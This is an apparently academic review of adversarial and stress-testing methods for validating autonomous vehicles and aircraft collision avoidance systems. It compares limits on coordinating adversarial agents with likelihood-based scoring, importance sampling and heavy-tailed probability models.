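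The other checks are also looser than the researchers' term "hard" suggests. Success against the replayed car fell only from 96.2% without rule or physical checks to 92.4% with both. Even with both, 13.0% of scenes broke the acceleration limit and 19.4% broke the sideways acceleration limit.

A larger problem is that the tested car replays a recorded path and never tries to escape. The supporting vehicles are meant to close escape routes, so they can't affect whether it crashes without hitting it, which the rules forbid. They could help only against a car that reacts. Attack success fell to 39.0% against a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning. None of Wang and colleagues' comparisons removes the supporting vehicles when the tested car can react, so how much these vehicles contribute is unknown.

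More importantly, vehicles that are banned from touching the tested car can still be coordinated. KG-ASG scores a potential supporting vehicle on whether it can reduce the tested car's room to escape and whether it can interfere at about the time of the main conflict. The van and the rear car in the boxed-in scene would score well on both. Neither touches the tested car, so the scene could comply with the ban on contact.

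When the tested car avoids a crash, KG-ASG builds a new attack around the path the car actually drove, up to five times. If the car escaped by steering, the next attempt strengthens the blocking at its side. If it escaped by braking early, the next attempt delays the danger to leave less braking distance. If the vehicles reached the conflict point at different times, the system realigns their timing.

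These retries raised the success rate from 47.4% to 55.4% against a standard car-following controller, from 44.6% to 51.8% against a cruise controller and from 39.0% to 53.0% against an expert controller. Human drivers get no such second attempt. The gain of 7 to 14 points roughly measures how much the attackers benefit from hindsight, which a test meant to limit coordination would have to exclude. KG-ASG makes crashes easier to interpret, but it doesn't restrict the shared plan or the information used to make it.

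### What an attacker may know about the response

Some researchers restrict the information available to the attacker. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) plan the attacker's path against a version of the tested car that doesn't react to the attack. They then fix that path and work out how the car could respond once the attack is visible, so the attacker can't adjust to the response. The response also shows that the car can escape, which makes it more meaningful if a real planner later fails in the same scene.

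The example of a vehicle cutting in shows why it matters whether the attack is fixed before the other car responds. When the method optimised the attacker against a car that was already responding, the attacker adapted to the response, cut in and braked to a standstill. A car that hadn't reacted would have hit it. When the attack was fixed beforehand, the attacker cut in and slowed down ahead, and moderate braking was enough to avoid a collision.

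Even with this restriction, the attacker knows where the car would have gone if undisturbed, which another driver wouldn't know. The attacker also can't react to the car once its own path is fixed, whereas a real driver who cuts in may notice the car behind and speed up again. The method avoids coordination between adversaries by using a single attacker in each scene.

### One adversary among ordinary vehicles

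Using a single adversary is already common. Zeng and colleagues report that most recent driving methods they review guide one designated attacker. In *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026), for example, a model that interprets images and text picks one vehicle as the possible adversary, and all the others drive normally.

One adversary can produce a wide range of dangerous scenes. Of the pre-crash situations listed by the US road safety agency, public driving data could represent 16 types, and Zeng and colleagues generated at least one valid scene for 11 of them. Xiao and colleagues' system, CARS, also uses one active adversary at a time. A model of a careful and competent driver would have avoided 88.7% of its crashes, about twice the share for the best other generator tested. However, CARS is designed to produce avoidable crashes, so the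 number of adversaries may not explain the difference.

CARS also applies the limit of one adversary to each step rather than to the whole run. It rescores the surrounding vehicles at every step, and in 12% to 16% of runs it hands the adversary's role to another vehicle. By then, the first vehicle may already have changed the tested car's position or speed, so both vehicles can contribute to a crash even though they never attack together.

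*ScenePilot* tests whether one adversary is enough in busy traffic. Its design lets one policy control all the surrounding agents, but in this experiment only one vehicle was adversarial. The researchers added 30 or 50 ordinary vehicles, run by the simulator's own traffic software, to a scene in which the tested car turns left across oncoming traffic. The average collision rate rose from 0.89 with no extra vehicles to 0.91 with either 30 or 50. *ScenePilot* concludes that the single adversary still supplies most of the pressure and that the added traffic makes the scene slightly harder by filling gaps and changing the timing.

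The crash rate had little room to rise. One of the three tested controllers already crashed in 99% of runs in the empty scene, and the other two in 83% and 85%. All three were also very simple, receiving only four inputs: the distance to the next waypoint, speed, turning rate and whether a vehicle was in front. Because none of these inputs covers the next lane, a helper that blocks that lane can't affect the controller's decisions.

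The same adversarial method was much less effective against more capable systems. In another set of left-turn scenes, generated against the simulator's built-in autopilot, the autopilot crashed in only 11% of runs. A driving system that plans from a map-like view of the scene crashed in 15%, and one that drives from camera and laser data crashed in 16%. A second adversary could therefore raise the crash rate more against these systems. Those tests did not include dense traffic or a second adversary, so the rise from 0.89 to 0.91 doesn't show whether one adversary is enough against a good driver.

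Other evidence suggests that one attacker isn't always enough. The ACAS X coordination flaw needed three aircraft. In Liu, Mu and colleagues' merging test, a lone attacker never made one of the learned policies crash, but two attackers sometimes did. Nie and colleagues likewise hold that one attacker is enough in some scenes, but that the worst failure in others requires several.

A single adversary in traffic can still find some of these failures if an ordinary vehicle happens to fill the missing role. Suppose a crash needs one adversary and one ordinary vehicle in a certain position, and a vehicle is there in 1% of runs. A test of 500 runs then has about a 99% chance of including the combination at least once. If the crash instead needs two ordinary vehicles, each in position in 1% of runs and independently of the other, the combination occurs on average once in 10,000 runs, and the same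 test has about a 5% chance of including it.

Limiting a test to one adversary prevents adversaries from conspiring, so combinations of vehicle actions occur about as often as the simulated traffic produces them. This is partly an advantage for a tester who cares about real operation, but the test can easily miss a rare combination that would be catastrophic. The result also depends on how the ordinary vehicles behave. If a real obstruction would make several drivers brake or change lane at once, but the simulated drivers ignore it or respond separately, the test will produce the dangerous combination too rarely.

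## The case that the probability model matters more than who controls the agents

Limiting coordination between agents excludes improbable scenes only indirectly. Even with one adversary, a test can include a car swerving into oncoming traffic to hit the tested car, which hardly ever happens. Supporters of the third position would drop the limit and judge each scene by its probability. A single search could then control every surrounding agent, as long as a probability model scores all their behavior.

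Lee and colleagues argue that a search for failures has to account for probability, because in many domains it can almost always find one. For example, an oncoming car can cross the centre line too late for any tested car to avoid it. A developer learns little from knowing that such a crash is possible, and more from knowing which crashes are most likely.

### How adaptive stress testing scores a failure

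Adaptive stress testing turns this into an optimisation problem. Let sₜ be the state of the simulation at time step t, and xₜ the disturbance that the search chooses there. The model supplies p(xₜ | sₜ), the probability of that disturbance in that state. The search looks for the disturbances that

maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(xₙ | sₙ), subject to the final state being a failure.

The product assumes that disturbances at different time steps are independent once the state is known. When the search steers several agents, xₜ covers all of them, so the probability of a squeeze by three drivers takes into account the behaviour of all three.

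Reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, not a product, so Lee and colleagues take logarithms. The search receives log p(xₜ | sₜ) at every step before the end. If the run ends in a failure, it also receives a fixed bonus R. If the run ends safely, it loses d, the miss distance, which in the aircraft tests is the distance between the aircraft at their closest point. The totals are

failing path: R + log(probability of the path)

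safe path: −d + log(probability of the path)

All failures earn the same bonus, so the failure with the highest total is the most probable one. The miss distance matters only before the search finds a failure, when the search uses it to identify which safe paths came close.

Suppose, as before, that the squeeze has a probability of one in a million when the three drivers act independently, and that a driver swerves into oncoming traffic with a probability of 1 in 100 million. Their scores, the natural logarithms of these probabilities, are about −13.8 and −18.4, so the search ranks the squeeze higher even though it takes three vehicles. Ranking by the number of vehicles would reverse the order. If debris raised the probability of the whole squeeze to 1 in 100, and the model included that effect, the squeeze's score would rise to about −4.6. The third position is attractive because the score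 depends on what makes a scene unlikely, for which the number of adversaries is at best a rough substitute.

### Failure comes first and likelihood second

However, the search puts finding a failure ahead of finding a likely one. If the gap between the bonus and the miss penalty is large enough, any failing path scores higher than any safe one, as Lee and colleagues intend. The search will therefore return even the most improbable failure if it can find no other.

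Taking the logarithm of the probability makes the ordering hard to overturn. One near-collision between aircraft had a probability density of 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, but its natural logarithm is only about −37, so it loses about 37 points. If the search measures miss distance in feet, a safe encounter in which the aircraft pass 1,000 feet apart loses 1,000 points. The near-collision therefore scores much higher, even without a bonus.

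The imbalance is larger in a driving version by Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, where a car approaches a pedestrian at a crosswalk. It replaces the log-probability with the Mahalanobis distance, which for a single quantity is the number of standard deviations from the average. A run without a collision receives a penalty of 100,000 points, plus 10,000 times the remaining distance between car and pedestrian. The most likely collision they found had a total Mahalanobis penalty of about 92. Over a 50-step run, the pedestrian's behaviour and the other disturbances could deviate by 2,000 units at every step without exceeding the fixed penalty for a safe outcome. The researchers divided the possible starting conditions into 32 regions, and their best search found a collision in all of them.

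With a smaller penalty for safe runs, the search tends to find fewer but likelier failures. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a commercial self-driving truck system. Their search added errors to the truck's estimate of where a car cutting in was, rather than steering several drivers. With a fixed penalty of 10,000 for a safe run, 96% of runs ended in a collision, with an average log-probability of about −5,360. With a penalty of 1,000, 72% did, with an average of about −2,120. A penalty of 5,000 broke the trend by producing fewer collisions than 1,000, but the researchers also conclude that a small penalty gives fewer, likelier failures. The tester therefore has to choose how much improbability to accept, because the method does not determine how much is right.

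### What replaying random seeds lets the search know

The ACAS X prototypes were compiled programs with hidden internal state, so Lee and colleagues could not save an encounter partway through and return to it. Instead, they controlled the simulator through its random number generator. A random seed is a number that fixes what the generator draws next. The same list of seeds always reproduces the same encounter, including every pilot command and ACAS X instruction. To go back to second 20, the search restarts the encounter, replays the first 20 seeds and then tries a different one.

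Monte Carlo tree search chooses which seeds to try. It builds a tree of seed sequences and spends more runs on branches that have scored well, while still trying those it has explored less. New seeds are random, so the pilot commands they produce are ordinary draws from the model of how pilots fly. The search becomes adversarial by choosing among 2,000 attempts per two-aircraft encounter and 1,000 per three-aircraft encounter.

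The search can use information that a real pilot would not have. A pilot who starts to descend at second 20 does not know what the collision avoidance system will advise at second 25, but the search can run the encounter, record the advice and go back to change the earlier manoeuvre. It can also rely on the simulated pilots to comply perfectly, five seconds after a first instruction and three seconds after later ones. In several of the near mid-air collisions, well-timed vertical manoeuvres made the aircraft cross in altitude during one pilot's five-second delay. That pilot, now below the other aircraft, then followed the instruction to climb.

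A search can have this kind of foresight without using seeds. Koren and Kochenderfer's general condition is that the search must control all the randomness in the simulation. The search's choices then fully determine the tested system's response. With several agents, each can time its actions to exploit the others' future moves as well as the system's.

Someone who trusts the probability model can correctly reply that foresight changes which path the search finds but not that path's probability. However, the probability of one exact path can be a poor guide to the probability of a type of failure. Suppose a pilot makes a certain turn once during an encounter, and the turn is equally likely to come in any of 30 seconds. One tested system fails whenever the pilot turns, and another fails only if the turn comes in the 21st second. The likeliest failing path is equally probable for both systems,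 so both searches produce the same score, even though the first system fails 30 times as often.

### What the aircraft searches found

In the two-aircraft tests, Lee and colleagues took the starting positions and the pilots' behaviour from a statistical model that MIT Lincoln Laboratory had built from radar records of US airspace. A single search set both pilots' acceleration, climb or descent, and turns, except for their vertical response to an instruction from ACAS X. Of 100 encounters, 18 ended in a near mid-air collision. A search that ends without one is inconclusive, because the starting positions may not allow one or the search may have missed it.

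The table lists five of the published encounters with their densities. The last comes from a separate comparison with TCAS, the older system that ACAS X replaces.

| Encounter | Density under the model | The researchers' judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft cross in altitude during a pilot's response delay | 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ | Several factors combined, including well-timed vertical moves |
| One of two aircraft turns very fast while the other descends steeply | 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | "Operationally very unlikely" |
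| One of three aircraft has to avoid one below and one closing from above | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶ | Extremely rare, and perhaps unsolvable |
| Three aircraft all receive conflicting coordination messages | 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ | Very rare, but a known fault worth fixing |
| One of two aircraft turns while climbing very fast; TCAS copes | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | Operationally very rare |

The two three-aircraft rows are the best evidence for the third position. Under the model, the coordination flaw was nearly six billion times as probable as the squeeze that may have had no solution. An engineer who reviewed the failures from most to least probable would have reached the flaw first, even with no limit on how the search coordinated the pilots.

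This is only one pair of encounters, however, and densities are not probabilities. Lee and colleagues describe a density as an unnormalised measure of how likely an encounter is, and its size depends on the number and units of the random quantities it covers. So comparing two three-aircraft encounters of about the same length, as here, makes more sense than comparing a two-aircraft encounter with a three-aircraft one.

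The score also leaves out how likely the aircraft were to start in those positions. In the three-aircraft tests, the researchers placed the aircraft at equal angles on a circle, all flying towards its centre, and set the distances so that they would meet after about 40 seconds. Three aircraft seldom converge like this, but both three-aircraft densities cover only what the pilots did once the aircraft were in place.

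The judgements in the last column do not always follow the densities either. The encounter against TCAS has by far the highest density in the table, yet the researchers call its combination of turning and climbing fast operationally very rare. They also found near-collisions in which one aircraft, flying level and safely separated, suddenly accelerated towards another as they were about to pass. They think these are even rarer than the model predicts, partly because the simulator omits the early traffic alerts that warn real pilots of nearby aircraft. The model's errors therefore carry over into the ranking. How well such models describe agents acting together is a separate question.

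The comparison with TCAS also provides a check on unfair encounters that does not rely on small differences in density. The search runs two copies of the simulator with the same seeds, one containing ACAS X and the other TCAS, and is rewarded only when one system fails and the other does not. This excludes encounters that neither system could survive, although joint control can still favour encounters that exploit one system's particular weaknesses. Lee and colleagues kept the ten best paths from each of 2,700 starting positions. Only 28 of these 27,000 paths, from 10 starting positions, had a near mid-air collision with ACAS X but not with TCAS. The reverse search, for collisions with TCAS but not with ACAS X, found 39 paths from 22 starting positions.

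### Several stress testers without a likelihood score

A study can be called "adaptive stress testing" without scoring likelihood. *Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance* (Guo, Brittain and Wei, 2023) extended the method to several adversarial aircraft flying among several aircraft that the tested system controls. Each episode had 30 aircraft, including one, two or five adversaries, on two crossing routes. Each adversary could speed up, slow down or hold its speed.

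Each adversary receives its own reward, which is 1 point when its nearest neighbour is within 3 nautical miles, a smaller amount between 3 and 10, and nothing beyond that. But the adversaries train one shared neural network and then act separately, like the attackers in STARS, so the study still counts as joint control in the broad sense.

The reward has no term for how probable an adversary's speed changes are. The nearest neighbour may be another adversary, so two adversaries can earn points by approaching each other, which gives no information about the tested system. Conflicts purely between adversaries were rare, involving no more than 0.16 aircraft per episode for the trained adversaries when all aircraft could communicate.

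Guo and colleagues compared their adversaries with aircraft that chose speed changes at random. With one adversary, an average of 2.02 aircraft per episode had a conflict, against 1.20 for the random version. The figures were 3.89 and 2.12 with two adversaries, and 5.30 and 5.20 with five, so training added almost nothing in the largest group. Random speed changes by five aircraft may already disturb the traffic about as much as a trained group can. The researchers credit shared training with teaching adversaries to push tested aircraft into conflicts with each other. Such conflicts rose from 0.21 to 0.34 aircraft per episode with two adversaries, but fell from 0.27 to 0.17 with five. Without a likelihood term, an airspace operator can't use any of these figures to estimate how often such conflicts will happen.

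### Weighting failures by how often they would occur

A tester who wants a failure rate can use importance sampling. Instead of looking for the single most probable failure, the tester draws many scenes from a distribution q that makes failures common, and then corrects for the distortion. Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals*, give the standard estimate for N sampled scenes x₁ to x_N:

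failure rate ≈ (1/N) × the sum, over the scenes that failed, of p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

The estimate weights each failure by its natural probability p divided by its sampling probability q. On average it equals the true failure rate under p, provided q gives a nonzero probability to every scene that can fail.

Suppose a controller arranges the squeeze in half of all runs, although it would occur naturally in one run in a million. Its weight is 0.000001 / 0.5 = 0.000002. The controller also makes one car cut in dangerously in a tenth of runs, which would happen naturally in one run in a thousand, so a cut-in's weight is 0.001 / 0.1 = 0.01. The raw results contain five squeezes for every cut-in, but after weighting, the squeezes add 0.000001 to the failure rate and the cut-ins add 0.001, a thousand times as much.

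The expected estimate does not depend on who controlled the agents, how much they coordinated or what the search knew, because q cancels out. If orchestration is improbable under p, it contributes almost nothing to the estimate. Control affects only how many runs the tester needs for a reliable answer.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) applied this to simulated highway traffic in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They trained surrounding vehicles to make dangerous moves at selected moments, and rewarded them for making the estimated crash rate more precise rather than for causing crashes. The tested car crashed in 0.321% of these runs, compared with about 1.6 in 10 million in simulated natural traffic. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed within the precision of the tests, so a crash in the adversarial runs counted, on average, as about one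 twenty-thousandth of a crash. The method needed about 91,000 runs to reach a precision that took 190 million in natural traffic.

The same work also includes a search in which one network controlled the eight nearest vehicles and earned 20 points for each crash and nothing otherwise. Feng, Sun and colleagues used this search to generate unusual crashes and test their training method, but they took their crash rates from the weighted environment.

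Their experiments also show how weighting can fail without any obvious sign. In one variant, the policy under training also chose the runs it learned from. The raw crash rate rose during training, which made the test appear to improve, but the weighted estimate was too low. This can easily happen when a sampler concentrates on some crashes and rarely samples others, because those others have large weights. The researchers avoided the problem by collecting the training data with a separate, fixed policy.

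### Why weights collapse as agents are added

The weight of a scene is a product with one factor for every choice the sampler alters, so adding vehicles or time steps adds factors. With many factors, most weights become tiny and a few become huge, so a handful of runs determines the estimate, a problem known as weight degeneracy.

In a simple example, several vehicles surround the tested car, and each independently makes some rare manoeuvre with a natural probability of 1 in 100. For the car directly ahead, that manoeuvre is braking hard. The tested car crashes if and only if this happens, so the true crash rate is 1%. The sampler raises the probability of the rare manoeuvre to 1/2 for some of the vehicles, always including the car ahead. The table shows how many runs are needed to estimate the crash rate with a standard error of one tenth of its true value.

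| Vehicles whose behaviour the sampler alters | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| None (natural traffic) | 9,900 |
| 1 | 100 |
| 3 | about 670 |
| 5 | about 2,900 |
| 7 | about 11,300 |
| 10 | about 85,400 |

Altering only the car ahead cuts the number of runs needed by 99%. Each additional altered vehicle nearly doubles that number, and with seven or more, the test needs more runs than simulating ordinary traffic. With ten, the other nine vehicles all behave normally in only one of every 512 simulated crashes, but those crashes carry 91% of the total weight, so the rest hardly affect the result.

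Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, note that the efficiency of importance sampling falls exponentially with the number of variables, while that of plain random sampling does not. They therefore alter a few critical variables and draw the rest from natural behaviour. An unaltered vehicle's behaviour has the same probability under p and q, so its factor in the weight is 1. The approach relies on the fact that most crashes involve few vehicles over a short period. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) expresses the same idea as q(x) = q(x_c) × p(x_−c), where x_c stands for the critical variables and x_−c for the rest.

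*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an independent safety test that uses a current form of this method. At each time step, the program takes every manoeuvre open to each surrounding vehicle and multiplies its natural probability by the estimated chance that it would cause a crash with the tested car. It adds up the results for each vehicle, then makes dangerous manoeuvres more frequent for the vehicle with the highest total, while all the others drive naturally. To estimate the chance of a crash, the program uses a model of human driving in place of the tested car, so it needs no access to the car's inner workings. This sampler can anticipate far less than a search that replays the tested system's actual reactions.

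In practice, the remedy weakens the third position. Importance sampling permits full joint control in principle, but the driving methods that estimate crash rates stay efficient by altering one vehicle at a time, much as supporters of limited coordination recommend. These methods can alter different vehicles in turn as the scene changes, but a squeeze that needs three simultaneous manoeuvres still happens only when two of them occur naturally, as in any test with a single adversary. This hardly affects the estimate of the overall crash rate, because the squeeze is rare in real traffic too, but a developer looking for a fault like the three-aircraft coordination flaw would probably miss it.

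In recent work, Kruse and colleagues try to handle more variables at once with adaptive importance sampling, which draws a batch of scenes, keeps those closest to failure, fits a new sampling distribution to them and repeats. It is hard to describe how so many variables move together, because a full table of variances and covariances for 200 variables has 20,100 separate entries. The researchers instead assume that failures vary mainly along a few shared directions, eight in their tests, which takes about 1,600 numbers for each component of the distribution. This suits coordinated behaviour such as a squeeze, which is one pattern spread over many variables. In five tests with 40 to 202 variables, including a fighter jet's system for avoiding the ground, versions of this method had the smallest errors in the estimated failure rate. None of the tests involved several independent drivers, so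 the method's value for traffic is still uncertain.

Warner and colleagues also tried a generative model that learns to sample many different failures in proportion to their probability. It caused a collision in only 3.1% of evaluation runs, against 94.6% for adaptive stress testing, but its collisions were much more probable, with an average log-probability of about −1,490 against −2,870. Adaptive stress testing also tended to find the same pattern of error repeatedly. It is designed to find the most probable failure, but it missed these more probable ones, apparently because its search settled on an easy crash and stopped exploring.

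*Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) searches directly over the paths of several jointly controlled agents. It penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of generated scenes is from that of normal traffic. The penalty keeps the scenes near ordinary behaviour but, unlike a weight, does not by itself turn the number of crashes found into a crash rate.

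## Does a likelihood penalty remove unrealistic coordination?

A likelihood penalty ranks an orchestrated squeeze below an ordinary crash only if the probability model makes the squeeze less probable than the crash. A common kind of model instead makes several small matched deviations far more probable than one large deviation, so even a perfect search for the most likely failure returns the coordinated one first.

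Suppose n drivers surround the tested car, and each driver's behavior differs from the average driver's by some number of standard deviations. A deviation is positive if it takes room away from the tested car, as when a driver follows more closely or brakes harder than usual. The tested car crashes when the deviations add up to c or more.

### Many small deviations or one large one

Assume first that the drivers are independent and that each deviation follows a normal distribution (the bell curve). Let the cost of a scene be the amount by which its log-density falls below that of a scene in which every driver is exactly average. For deviations x₁ to xₙ,

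cost = (x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²) / 2

The squares make large deviations expensive, so the cheapest way to reach the total c is to give every driver the same share, c/n. The cost is then

n × (c/n)² / 2 = c² / (2n)

With c = 8, the penalty is 32 if one driver supplies the whole deviation, 16 if two drivers each deviate by 4, and 8 if four drivers each deviate by 2. The penalty is a negative log density, so the difference of 24 between one driver and four gives the four-driver scene about 26 billion times the probability density of the one-driver scene.

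The ranking is correct if the model is correct. Under the model, four drivers' deviations total 8 or more in about one in 31,600 scenes, while a particular driver deviates by 8 or more in about 6 of every 10¹⁶. In most failures under this model, several drivers happen to be a little aggressive at the same moment, without any plan.

The boxed-in scene may be a failure of this kind. If so, the likelihood penalty would move it up the ranking, even though supporters of limited coordination distrust this scene most. Whether it should rank higher depends partly on how the model handles extreme behaviour.

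### Light tails and heavy tails

In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values become rare more slowly than in any exponential distribution. Nair, Wierman and Zwart (2022), in *Catastrophes, Conspiracies, and Subexponential Distributions*, a chapter of their book on heavy tails, describe two ways a sum of random values can become unusually large. Under the conspiracy principle, which holds for common light-tailed distributions such as the normal, many slightly large values combine. Under the catastrophe principle, which holds for most common heavy-tailed distributions, one huge value accounts for nearly the whole sum.

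Wierman, in *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, illustrates the difference between light and heavy tails with a class of 50 students. If their heights add up to about 300 feet, many of them are probably just over six feet tall. If their Instagram followers add up to 1,025,000, one student is probably a celebrity with about a million. Rhee (2019) similarly describes system-wide failures as everything going wrong under light tails and a few catastrophes occurring under heavy ones.

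The table repeats the calculation for four independent drivers and a total of 8, with two other distributions. The Laplace distribution has an exponential tail on each side, so it is on the boundary between light-tailed and heavy-tailed. Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom is heavy-tailed. All three distributions have a standard deviation of 1. The penalties are comparable only within a row.

| Distribution of each driver's deviation | One driver deviates by 8 | Two deviate by 4 each | Four deviate by 2 each |
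|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 32 | 16 | 8 |
| Laplace | 11.3 | 11.3 | 11.3 |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 8.3 | 11.3 | 12.9 |

With Laplace tails, every split of the total deviation among the drivers receives the same penalty as long as no driver deviates in the helpful direction, so the penalty does not distinguish a squeeze by several drivers from a deviation by one driver alone. If all splits are equally likely, the driver with the largest deviation contributes 52% of the total on average, so the typical failure is uneven but still involves several drivers.

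With Student's t, the split with the lowest penalty gives one driver a deviation of 7.6 and each of the others 0.13. Its penalty is 8.25, slightly lower than the penalty for one driver deviating by 8 alone. The same search, still under joint control, would now return a crash in which one driver does something extreme and the rest drive almost normally.

The two models give similar probabilities for the squeeze itself. All four drivers deviate by 2 or more in about 2.7 of every 10 million scenes under the normal model and 1.7 under Student's t. But the chance that at least one driver deviates by 8 or more is about 2.5 in 10¹⁵ under the normal model and 1.6 in 1,000 under Student's t. The ranking therefore reverses because of the probability of a gross error by one driver, which gives no information about how drivers coordinate.

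Light tails seem to suit ordinary variation in speed, following distance and reaction time, because many small influences add up and drivers correct themselves when they drift too far. Heavy tails better suit distraction, a misread signal or a driver who falls asleep, because nobody corrects the error while it grows. A model fitted mainly to ordinary driving can therefore be accurate almost all the time and still rank failures in the wrong order.

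### When drivers affect one another

Drivers also respond to the same road and to each other. Keep the normal distribution for each driver, but let every pair of drivers have correlation r. When one driver deviates by 1, each of the others then deviates by r on average, so the total changes by 1 + (n − 1)r. The equal split remains the cheapest, and its cost becomes

c² / (2n(1 + (n − 1)r))

The table shows the results for four drivers and a total of 8.

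| Correlation between drivers | Cost of the most likely failure | Chance of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.2 | about 1 in 540 |
| 0 | 8 | about 1 in 31,600 |
| −0.2 | 20 | about 1 in 8 billion |

Shared causes, such as debris on the road, make r positive, and drivers who give way to a hemmed-in neighbour make it negative. Both can happen on the same road, and the balance between them may change from one second to the next.

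Each driver's marginal distribution is identical in all three rows, so checking drivers individually would find no difference. A product of marginals always gives the middle row. It underestimates the failure probability by a factor of about 59 if the true correlation is 0.3, and overestimates it by a factor of about 250,000 if the true correlation is −0.2. Overestimation matters more for orchestrated failures, because the model gives a high likelihood to a squeeze that real drivers would have prevented by giving way.

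Drivers' deviations can be uncorrelated without being independent. On an icy road, every driver's behaviour may vary more, so large deviations tend to occur together even if their directions are unrelated. A multivariate Student's t distribution represents this with one random scale that all the drivers share. With 3 degrees of freedom and no correlation, the penalty is 9.9 for four deviations of 2 and 14.6 for a single deviation of 8. The matched failure again has the lower penalty, although each driver's own distribution has the same heavy tail as in the earlier table. Heavy tails therefore stop the penalty from favouring matched deviations only if the drivers' lapses are independent.

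### Penalties that measure distance from the average

Koren and Kochenderfer used the Mahalanobis distance in place of the log-probability in their crosswalk test. With several quantities, it also takes account of the correlations between them. For a set of deviations x with average μ and covariance matrix Σ, it is

M(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

A combination that agrees with the correlations has a smaller distance than one that goes against them. The most likely four-driver failures have distances of 2.9 when r is 0.3, 4 when r is 0, and 6.3 when r is −0.2. The measure can account for dependence between drivers if the tester supplies the right covariances. A diagonal matrix sets every covariance to zero, which amounts to assuming that the drivers' deviations are uncorrelated.

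For a normal distribution, the log-density falls with half the square of the Mahalanobis distance from the mean. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, recommend a penalty proportional to the log-probability, but their crosswalk example uses the distance without squaring it. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes the distance as a proxy for an action's probability, and *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) as related to the log-probability.

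Using the unsquared distance changes which failures score well. A pedestrian who deviates by 1 at each of eight time steps receives a total penalty of 8, and so does one who deviates by 8 in a single step. Under a normal model, the penalties would be 4 for the first and 32 for the second. With the unsquared distance, a sudden lurch therefore appears as likely as a slight, steady drift.

With several agents, the result also depends on how the tester combines their deviations. A single distance for all four drivers is 8 when one driver deviates by 8 but only 4 when each deviates by 2, so the search favors the coordinated failure. If the tester instead adds up a separate distance for each driver, both failures score 8. This seemingly minor choice can therefore determine whether the search favors coordination.

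Because the distance uses only averages, variances and correlations, it can't distinguish light tails from heavy ones. For the four independent drivers with Student's t distributions, it would still rank the squeeze as more plausible than the lone error, although the lone error has about 100 times the probability density. ElGhourabi (2012), who studied stress scenarios for financial stability, adds that the distance isn't applicable to fat-tailed risks when their average and variance are unknown.

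### Plausibility limits in bank stress tests

Banks have a similar problem. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international banking standards, requires stress tests to use scenarios that are both plausible and severe. *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues, 2009) proposes that a bank set a maximum Mahalanobis distance k, which limits how implausible a scenario can be, and then search for the worst loss within that limit. Adaptive stress testing instead starts with a given failure and looks for the most plausible way to reach it.

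Their example is a portfolio of 100 Swiss franc loans worth €1 million in total. A hand-picked scenario in which the economy shrinks by 3% has a distance of 5.42. For borrowers with the lower of two credit ratings, it reduces the bank's expected profit only from €16,001 to €15,950. The worst scenario at the same distance produces an expected loss of €98,101. Searching over all the factors together found a much more harmful scenario that was equally plausible by this measure, which supports the case for joint control.

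Breuer and colleagues also measure how much of the loss requires several factors to move at once. They set one factor to its worst-case value, keep the others at their expected values and calculate the loss. For these loans, with a limit of 4, the exchange rate alone accounts for 65.3% of the worst-case loss, the interest rate for 0.4% and the size of the economy for 0.1%. About a third of the loss arises only when the factors move together. A driving tester could apply the same method to a crash by keeping one driver's deviation and returning the other drivers to average behaviour. Like Wachi's re-runs with fewer vehicles, this would identify failures that need a combination of deviations, and it would also measure how much each crash depends on that combination.

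When a bank wants to stress only a few factors, Breuer and colleagues set the others to their expected values given the stressed ones. They prove that no other choice is more plausible if the factors follow an elliptical distribution, such as the multivariate normal or multivariate Student's t. In a test with a single adversary that deviates by 3 standard deviations and has a correlation of 0.3 with each neighbour, the most plausible neighbours therefore deviate by 0.9. Keeping them exactly average makes the scene less realistic, even though it looks less coordinated.

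### Why scores change with the number of agents

Suppose a search adds up raw log-densities, and each driver's behaviour at each time step is a normal variable with standard deviation 1. Even exactly average behaviour then reduces the score by 0.92 per driver per step. With four drivers, ten steps reduce it by about 37 points, which is more than the 24 points separating the four-driver failure from the one-driver failure. A lone driver who causes a crash ten steps earlier would therefore outrank the squeeze only because the run ended sooner. In other units, a longer run can raise the score, because a density above 1 has a positive logarithm.

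Subtracting the score of average behaviour solves this, as does using the Mahalanobis distance, which is zero for average behaviour. But real drivers are never exactly average. Under the normal model, ordinary variation adds about half a point to the penalty for each quantity. An ordinary scene with two drivers and 50 time steps, with one quantity per driver at each step, therefore has a penalty of about 50, give or take 7. With ten drivers, the penalty is about 250, give or take 16. A fixed cut-off of 100 would accept almost every ordinary scene with two drivers and reject almost every one with ten.

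One remedy is to choose the cut-off so that it always includes, say, 95% of ordinary scenes. But adding factors that have no effect on the outcome then still makes the worst case worse, as Breuer showed in *Overcoming dimensional dependence of worst case scenarios and maximum loss*. In an example from Breuer and colleagues, two risk managers describe the same bond portfolio, one with 150 factors and the other with 310. With a 95% limit, the second manager calculates a maximum loss 1.4 times as high.

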